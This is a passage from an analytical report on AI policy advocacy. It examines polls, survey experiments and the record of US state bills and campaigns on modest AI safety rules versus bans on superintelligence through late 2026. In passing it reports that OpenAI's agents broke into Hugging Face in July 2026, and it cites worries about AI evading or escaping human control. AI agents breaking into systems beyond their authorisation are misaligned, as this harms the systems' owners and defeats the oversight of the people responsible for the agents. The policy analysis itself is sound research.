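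The ban has been less durable where countries feel threatened. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty and have since left.

Reed describes how campaigners against nuclear weapons tried to focus discussion on the weapons' effects on people instead of their role in national security, as the landmine campaign had done with mines. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, possess or use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, and neither has any member of NATO.

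Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope it will make the weapons shameful to own, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. But the treaty's members had no nuclear weapons to give up when they joined, whereas many members of the landmine treaty had mines to destroy. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would have much the same weakness if only countries without frontier AI developers signed it. Those countries might still have more influence than the nuclear treaty's members, because the most advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and either government could restrict its exports.

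## What polls and survey experiments on AI policy show

Few polls ask voters to weigh modest measures against sweeping ones, but the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) does. In June 2026 the institute, an American think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time, changing the alternative each time. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results by party (the rest of each group were unsure).

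| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Mandatory standards over a temporary ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| No local data centres over data centres without AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |
| Data centres with AI safeguards over no local data centres | 47–38 | 44–44 | 54–29 | 42–41 |

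The standards would make companies build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. With no regulation, only the users of AI would be responsible for illegal activity.

Voters do not seem to find a ban outrageous. Asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, nearly four times as many as chose no regulation. The ban was also the more popular option among Republicans. But two-thirds of voters preferred standards when the choice was between standards and a ban. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of having no rules more than a wish for prohibition.

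The data-centre questions showed a similar pattern. The institute worded the local ban identically both times, yet support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards, and by similar amounts in every party. The safeguards covered matters such as security, transparency and retraining for workers, but not noise, water or electricity bills, so people who opposed a data centre for those reasons had little reason to change their answer. Some other opponents may have objected mainly to AI without rules, or just welcomed a compromise.

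These results suggest that a campaign asking for both standards and a ban risks losing support for the ban more than for the standards. Voters compare a ban with having no law until a standards law passes, and then they compare it with the standards, much like the legislator in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Support for the ban might then be closer to 21% than to 63%. The same could happen before any law passes if the campaign reminds people in its own letter that standards are an option.

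That probably overstates the loss. The survey made people pick one policy even if they wanted both, whereas a campaign for both would add a ban to standards. The difference between 78% and 66% also does not show that a ban makes standards less popular, because many of the 21% who preferred the ban would presumably still choose standards over nothing.

The institute designed and ran the survey, and the title it chose suggests that it was pleased with the answers. The wording favored the standards option, which included a promise to prevent two frightening dangers, while the ban option mentioned none. The standards option also rested on the assumption that companies know how to stop an advanced system from evading control.

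The participants came from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys. The institute weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but weighting can't fully correct for the kind of person who joins a panel. But when the institute paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, the results were close. The same people seem to have answered all the pairs, since the institute reports no separate sample sizes for each pair, so some may have adjusted their later answers to fit their earlier ones.

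### How many voters would accept a package

Using the survey to estimate support for a combined package requires strong assumptions. One is that a legislature must either pass the standards and the temporary ban together or leave AI unregulated. Another is that voters back the package only if they would choose each part over no regulation.

On those terms, support must be between 41% and 63%. It would be 63%, the share who chose the ban, if all of them also chose the standards. The minimum is 41% because the 22% who did not choose the standards and the 37% who did not choose the ban make up at most 59% of voters. If the two preferences were unrelated, support would be about 49%.

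By the same calculation, between 55% and 73% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans would support the package. It would therefore have a majority among Democrats, but might not have one among Republicans.

The true overlap is probably in the upper half of the range, because the same people tend to like both kinds of measure. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning advanced AI.

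The range depends heavily on the assumptions:

- Voters may weigh the parts against each other. A man who likes the standards a great deal and slightly dislikes the ban could back the package, in which case support could exceed 63%.
- Voters who would accept either measure alone may find the two together excessive, which could take support below 41%.
- The calculation counts unsure voters as opponents. If they all accepted both measures instead, the range would be 75% to 83%.

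The survey does not test any of these assumptions because it never offered the two measures together.

A later poll, conducted by Data for Progress in September 2026, did ask about a combination. Of more than 1,300 likely voters asked about the Sanders–Casar bill, 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

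That is above the 63% ceiling in the example, but the two figures aren't comparable. Both measures in the poll were sweeping, and voters could only support or oppose them, not choose standards instead. The poll also came after the Hugging Face hack. Data for Progress did not report support for the pause and the ban separately, so the results don't show whether one made the other more popular.

### Wide support, with conditions

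Polls that ask about AI measures one at a time find large majorities in favor of almost all of them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 89% of American adults supported making companies disclose safety test results, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system.

If 89% of people already support a measure, adding a sweeping demand can raise that support by at most 11 points through a contrast effect, but could lower it by far more through backlash. The sweeping demand could still help by making people care more about the subject, which these questions do not measure.

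Sweeping measures also poll well, especially when the question includes a condition for ending them. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of respondents favoured pausing development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Because the question ties the pause to stronger regulation, some people may have said yes mainly because they wanted the regulation.

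In the June 2026 survey where only 21% chose a ban over standards, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That statement is close to the Future of Life Institute's petition, which also makes public support a condition. The two answers can be consistent, because a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would start at once, while a rule about smarter-than-human AI might not affect a company's next model. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and this one had no competing option.

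Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters in a September 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute already said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

By the autumn of 2026, many Americans wanted more than safety rules for AI but less than a halt. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans chose "too fast". According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. Campaigns for testing and campaigns for a pause could both claim the people who wanted a slowdown as supporters.

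Voters can support a sweeping measure without seeing a high risk of human extinction from AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 33% of Americans saw such a risk, about half the share who had backed the Sanders–Casar bill a month earlier. The bill's other supporters may have thought a small chance of extinction was reason enough, or had other worries, such as hacking (rated a high risk by 73%) and job losses (65%).

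Competition with China could weaken this support, because opponents of a ban would bring it up far more often than pollsters do. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Swartz's firm asked 2,702 registered voters to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Many voters apparently want both stricter rules and a lead over China, and their answer depends on which one the question brings to mind.

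### Does a worldwide rule help?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 to find out which features of AI policy matter to them. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each person sees pairs of invented proposals, picks one from each pair and rates both. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants judged them for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

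Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the proposals' other two features. Every option scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so respondents preferred some kinds of regulation but didn't reject the others.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. This matters most for sweeping demands such as a superintelligence treaty, because making a rule international won it no extra support in the United States or China, the two countries whose agreement such a treaty would need most.

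This is somewhat encouraging for an American campaign, since asking for international rules did not measurably reduce support either. However, the proposals referred only to "international" regulation in general. None included a ban, a pause or a duty to stop if China stopped, any of which might have provoked a stronger reaction.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary participants with well-educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs. This group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation and a stronger one for government over company control. Legislators and their staff mostly resemble this group, so they may be less eager to restrain AI for safety's sake than polls of the general public would suggest.

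### Warnings change opinions more than actions

Campaigns also want people to do something, such as sign a petition. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages about AI and jobs lead people to act. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictional politician, while a control group read none. The politician promised to promote AI and automation in an optimistic version, to protect workers from them in a pessimistic version, and to do both in a balanced version.

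| Statement | Change in the share who wanted politicians to intervene | Change in the share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

Among participants shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, which took the same three positions. The pessimistic statement increased demand for action by politicians but did not make people more willing to act themselves. When participants could follow a link and sign a real petition, only about 3% of the whole sample did.

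Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. Their results for the optimistic and balanced statements support this, but the pessimistic statement, which is most like a safety campaign's message, did not measurably reduce it. The effects on opinion had also faded about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups.

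The balanced statement moved opinion toward intervention, but less than the pessimistic statement did, and it made people less willing to sign anything. This is a warning to campaigns that mix messages. However, the statement combined support for AI with protection from it, whereas a campaign for a reporting law and a ban seeks restraint in both of its demands. The statements were also about jobs, and none proposed halting AI development.

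### Catastrophe and everyday harm

Campaigners usually justify a ban on superintelligence by warning of catastrophe, while modest laws can rest on harms that people already know about. Combining the demands would be risky if talk of catastrophe made people care less about those harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which participants who encountered warnings of existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This is fairly encouraging for campaigns that combine the demands, although the experiment measured concern rather than support for any law. Warnings of catastrophe could still draw legislators' attention or research money away from present harms.

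Warnings of catastrophe seem to be a poor way to get people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children scored highest on average, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

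Existential risk came last or second to last of the six messages in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. They tested reasons for worrying about AI without attaching any demand to them, and they ran the survey nine months before the Hugging Face hack.

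The hack may have made catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the hack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

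Engagious recommends that the script start with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, move to the hack, then to catastrophic risks, and end with specific remedies. The remedies were mostly modest and included government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch". Participants in the first round supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also reacted better to specific measures than to "more regulation". A campaign for incident reporting may therefore not need to convince the public that AI could end civilisation, though a campaign for a ban probably does.

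The firm did not report testing the same script in a different order, so the effect of order is unknown. Public events and other parts of the script also changed between rounds, and focus groups are too small to measure opinion reliably. Still, the groups offered one hint that a sweeping demand could help a modest one. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. For such people, a call for a treaty may answer an objection to domestic rules.

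British research also found that people respond to specific demands. In *UK Compass*, survey participants rated five policy messages moment by moment. The most successful messages identified who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done. Hopeful messages without a concrete plan did well at first but lost their appeal when people thought about them. These results suggest that "make companies report serious incidents within three days" should do better than a ban with no explanation of how it would be enforced. But the Sanders–Casar bill might do well too, because it specifies a regulator and prison terms.

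### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to see a modest AI demand alone and others to see it with a sweeping one. Marshall and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on climate policy. For AI, nobody has measured whether a call for a ban raises or lowers support for incident reporting, or for whom.

The AI Policy Institute's earlier *New Poll* presented both modest and sweeping demands in a choice between four approaches, from pausing the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. In that poll, 80% chose mandatory safety measures with government approval before release. Although this looks like a contrast effect, with most people choosing a middle course between two extremes, the measures might have been just as popular without the pause, because the institute did not report asking a separate group the same question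 with that option removed. In June 2026, a slightly different version of the measures did almost as well when the only alternative was no regulation.

In a proper test, each participant would read one of five letters and then answer the same question about an incident-reporting law. One letter would request only the law. The other four would add a demand for a ban on superintelligence, each using a different one of the four forms of coupling. Researchers could also show half the participants an opponent's reply, because legislators would hear one.

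If 78% of people supported the law on its own, such a test would need about 3,000 people per letter, or 15,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change. A survey of 1,000 people split in half would reliably detect only a change of about seven points or more, and closer to ten if heavy weighting like the AI Policy Institute's reduced its precision. An ordinary poll could easily miss a difference as small as the one a radical agenda made in the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues.

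The public is also easier to study than the people who decide policy. Researchers could send the letters to legislative staff, some proposing the law alone and others the law with a ban. But with 400 responses split evenly between the two versions, the study would probably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more.

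## What happened to AI bills and campaigns

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest substitute is the record of what governments did while campaigners asked for both kinds of measure. Between March 2023 and the start of December 2026, no government imposed a general pause or a ban on frontier AI. Modest measures did better, though unevenly, and it is hard to tell how much the sweeping demands affected their success.

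### After the pause letter

No leading AI company stopped training because of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter. Elon Musk, who signed it, founded an AI company that same year. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* concluded that the letter "pretty much did nothing", since OpenAI later released GPT-5.

That verdict is fair for the pause, but some of the letter's milder requests made progress within eight months. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models before release. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In November, 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models.

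Within a month of the letter's publication, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law called for a world summit on AI. They distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist statements but shared its concern about the speed of progress. A radical flank is supposed to help moderates in this way, although the summit that took place was a British initiative.

The letter is harder to credit for Britain's response. Britain announced a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots, which later became its safety institute, on 13 March 2023, nine days before the date on the letter. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and millions of people were already using ChatGPT, so governments would have had reason to act even if nobody had asked for a pause.

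On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit. The statement did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. If open letters influenced Sunak at all, this warning may have influenced him more than the demand for a pause.

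Some researchers thought the warning alone would harm modest measures. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, the linguist Emily Bender called the statement a media stunt that drew attention away from surveillance and exploitative labour. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face saw it as a way for companies to control the narrative. Biden's order gives their worry little support, because it covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous capabilities.

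President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Republican platform had promised to do this on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That is a complaint about Biden's politics and has no obvious connection to a pause.

### Four state bills

American states went further than Congress. None of the four bills below would have banned AI development, so the arguments against them show whether opponents blamed modest bills for other people's sweeping demands.

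Most of the companies that fought California's SB 1047 objected to the duties the bill itself would impose. OpenAI told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation, drive engineers out of the state and deal with security questions that belonged to the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would punish developers who shared their models openly for what other people did with them. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention campaigns for a pause.

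A few opponents attacked the supporters of SB 1047. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a handful of think tanks. This was an easy accusation to make because one of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. But LeCun ridiculed the fear of extinction, not the demand for a pause. The bill covered harms such as mass casualties, so Wiener would have had to talk about catastrophe even if nobody had proposed stopping AI development.

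Wiener's second attempt is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. People were still calling for a halt to AI development, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* two weeks before the signing. The main change was in the bill itself. Wiener had dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and followed the advice of experts Newsom appointed after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the new version, while trade groups complained that states should not write their own rules. One pair of bills is limited evidence, and Newsom may also have wanted to sign something after the criticism of his veto. Still, the contents of the two bills explain their different outcomes better than the demands other people were making at the time.

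New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with a rule against releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that removed the rule, cut the maximum fines and brought the law closer to California's. A simple explanation for the changes is that companies wanted weaker duties and Hochul had SB 53 as a model, although the institute's Statement on Superintelligence came out between those dates and could have hardened opposition. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the Center for AI Safety's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken legislation in both states while publicly favouring stronger oversight. If that is true, some of the weakening came from a company that supported modest rules.

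Sweeping demands had become much more prominent by the time Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. In March, Sanders had introduced his data-centre moratorium and the Pro-Human AI Declaration had appeared. Yet the Illinois House approved the bill unanimously, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and TechNet's complaint was about the audits. The summer's security incidents probably don't explain the result. The legislature's regular session ends in May, so members had almost certainly voted before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Companies already had to comply with California's law and were due to come under New York's in January 2027, so they may have had less to lose from a third.

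| Bill | Main duties | Main grounds of opposition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Annual audits, 72-hour incident reports, no release of unreasonably risky models | Harm to innovation and open models; a few opponents mocked fears of extinction | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | AI rules belong to Congress | In force since January 2026 |
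| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, 72-hour incident reports | Cost to innovation, and conflict with other states' rules | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72-hour incident reports, annual audits | The audits | Signed in July 2026, audits begin in 2028 |

### Attacks on "doomers"

Officials and investors who dislike AI regulation often call its supporters "doomers", whether or not they want to halt AI development. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture its regulators. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that described AI as something to be afraid of. Clark had not asked for a halt, and the bill Anthropic had most recently supported was SB 53.

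Two months later Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He complained about fifty different sets of rules and criticised one state law by name, Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. These complaints make it very unlikely that a campaign to ban superintelligence provoked the order.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had been just as broad in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress, along with "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Someone who objects to risk management has reason to oppose incident reporting whether or not anyone campaigns for a pause.

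#### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

By spring 2026, Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen helped found, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who led the effort to pass the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

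Bores's programme was mostly modest and did not include a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* lists mandatory reporting, independent safety testing and emergency plans that might include a kill switch. In April 2026 he added a tax on AI to fund direct payments to the public.

The fund spent more than $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour AI safety spent over $19 million supporting him, including more than $13 million from a network that Anthropic indirectly finances. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, about 35% to 39% with most votes counted.

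Lasher was the favourite throughout, so the result was not clearly a victory for the industry. He had the endorsement of the retiring congressman and of Governor Hochul, and at least $10 million in backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. On the betting market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when the fund entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote. According to Transformer, the fund's attacks helped make Bores nationally known and brought in much of the money on his side. Nobody can separate these effects, so his defeat is poor evidence about how voters treat modest AI rules.

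The fund's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees and support from rival political funds. The fund's strategists apparently saw little to gain from telling Manhattan Democrats that he wanted to restrain AI. Lasher promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, a more drastic measure than most of what Bores proposed. The fund's choice to oppose Bores therefore suggests that it was not reacting mainly to sweeping demands.

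The cryptocurrency industry's experience also suggests that Leading the Future would have existed even without calls to ban AI. The fund appears to have copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Cryptocurrency companies faced no comparable movement to ban their product, but they still thought it worthwhile to target a senator who wanted stricter rules as a warning to others. The bargaining model allows for this, because a fund that already has staff and money can fight at little extra cost.

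This doesn't rule out some additional backlash. Some donors may have given more because they feared a pause, and a fund with more money can enter more races. None of them has published an account of such a decision, but they would have little reason to.

#### Violence and distance

In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. A few weeks earlier, a lawful protest in the city against the AI race had drawn a few dozen to a couple of hundred people.

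Illinois enacted its law three months after the attack, even though such an attack should have been the easiest case for opponents to use to discredit the whole movement. State legislators may not have connected a crime in California with a reporting bill, and the safety groups had been careful to distance themselves from extreme language. The Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when recordings surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

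Safety advocates drew different lessons from the spring. Anton Leicht worried that a badly run popular movement would squander the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thought that Congress would legislate on AI in any case and would listen to whichever constituencies had organised. They disagreed partly about whom the movement needs to persuade. The state bills slightly support Leicht's view, since experts and companies shaped them far more than popular movements did, although the same insiders had not obtained a federal law.

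### A moratorium that spread

The demand to stop building data centres gained support faster than any other sweeping demand. When the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, most people dismissed it "out of hand", one of the group's directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the following March, other groups had joined, Sanders had introduced his bill, and dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering their own pauses. Republicans led some of these efforts. By June, a mainstream candidate such as Lasher could support a national moratorium and win.

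Campaigners can reasonably cite this as a case where an apparently extreme demand became respectable because people kept making it. Local grievances could also explain the change. Residents could object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the share of Americans very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year. A campaign to ban superintelligence can't draw on local grievances like these.

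The moratorium may not have made safety rules any easier to pass, either. Senator Warner and other moderates condemned it, as Leicht had observed, but they did not then enact a testing law in its place.

### Congress and the White House in autumn 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act won attention but little support outside the left of the Democratic Party. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw it as a top priority for Congress and for possible presidential candidates. Axios grouped Sanders with the "doomers" on an issue that does not split along the usual left-right lines. Trump had rejected the idea at the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced, saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

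The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress, and neither did milder ones. The Los Angeles Times reports that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. Congress had failed for years to pass an AI safety law before anyone proposed this ban, so the ban cannot have caused most of the deadlock.

Politicians also made more modest proposals in the same weeks. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. On 22 September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Newsom had just signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

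Gottheimer and Lawler could not have written a bill in response to an announcement made the same day. Moore and Newsom could have been responding to the ban, but the Los Angeles Times gives the more ordinary explanation that possible presidential candidates were hurrying to show they took AI seriously. Sanders may have contributed to that hurry, though several other people and the companies were also making AI a prominent issue.

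The White House then produced a modest measure. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term he now prefers for AI. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Illinois had made a version of the audits compulsory a few months earlier.

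The accord is a more likely example of the contrast effect than anything in Congress. Trump signed it six days after the bill was introduced, which let him refuse a ban and still appear to have acted. But the accord also fits the idea that a modest measure can substitute for a stronger one, because companies that promise to audit themselves can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary. On the day he introduced the bill, Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. If the proposed ban did help bring about the accord, its sponsors got something they had already called inadequate.

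After the Democrats' victory in the November elections, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* described an AI law as more likely under the new majority but noted that Trump could veto it. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in 2027, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders asked the incoming majority for a data-centre moratorium, a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, and Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for the same pause and ban. Neither mentioned incident reporting, so the most prominent advocates of a ban were no longer very visibly combining it with modest demands.

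### Britain's parliamentarians

In Britain, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, about one in twenty, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a law and an international agreement against developing superintelligence. A commentator in The Jakarta Post argued that whether Parliament passed a ban mattered less than the fact that AI safety was becoming a national security issue, because governments are more willing to accept economic costs for national security.

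Some supporters of a moratorium also want ordinary regulation. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt called for both a moratorium and targeted rules for the most powerful models. He also said that Britain need not sacrifice growth by imposing sweeping regulations, which is surprising in an argument for a moratorium, but he probably meant that most uses of AI would be left alone. Unlike protesters, he can put both requests to colleagues without looking like a radical, because he is a former minister.

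So far, the British case shows that a ban can attract respectable politicians, but it provides little evidence about modest measures. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, then repeatedly put off its bill. The delay began well before the 70 members took up the ban.

### Amodei's proposals and the replies

In the autumn, Anthropic moved further than any other leading company. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed legislation in a second essay on 30 November.

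The proposals are stricter than any of the state laws. Companies would have to assess risks both before training a model and before selling it. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Common Dreams (2026) also reports a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Such a wait is close to the border between modest and sweeping because it would delay one line of work for a few months at a time. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove California's power to act against a company before any harm occurred.

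In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented his plan as a middle course. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic also took some steps alone. Punto Informatico reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, and had given six outside researchers access much like that of its employees.

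Advocates of stronger measures were dissatisfied. Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts and that he and Sanders already had a bill. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI said the proposed waiting periods were too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators do not know how to determine what a model might later do, so approving models one at a time could give dangerous work official endorsement. Their objection applies to every testing law, including the approval rule in the Sanders–Casar bill, and is the most serious reason for a supporter of a ban to oppose a modest measure outright.

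Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted Anthropic. In posts that Common Dreams reproduced, he said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophe. He suggested that someone write the bill Amodei had described and see whether Anthropic backed it. Leahy and Gabe made a similar complaint in 2023. A company can look moderate next to calls for a pause, then use that reputation to push for weaker rules than it says it wants.

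#### The "MisAnthropic" statement

Twelve days before the second essay, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI might escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who urged people to think twice before investing. Anthropic went public the next day at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

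The statement's signatories disagreed about what should happen to AI. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster development, alongside academics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker. They all objected to one company's conduct, and their statement did not ask for any law. Amodei may have been more specific at the end of the month because of the statement, but he had been moving in that direction since September, and a legislative outline probably takes longer than twelve days to prepare.

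The episode is unusual for a radical flank because groups that want a halt attacked the best-known moderate company by name. Moderates usually worry that the public will confuse them with radicals, and this statement made that less likely. But it could still weaken modest demands by persuading legislators that the people who propose them are dishonest.

#### Critics who reject both camps

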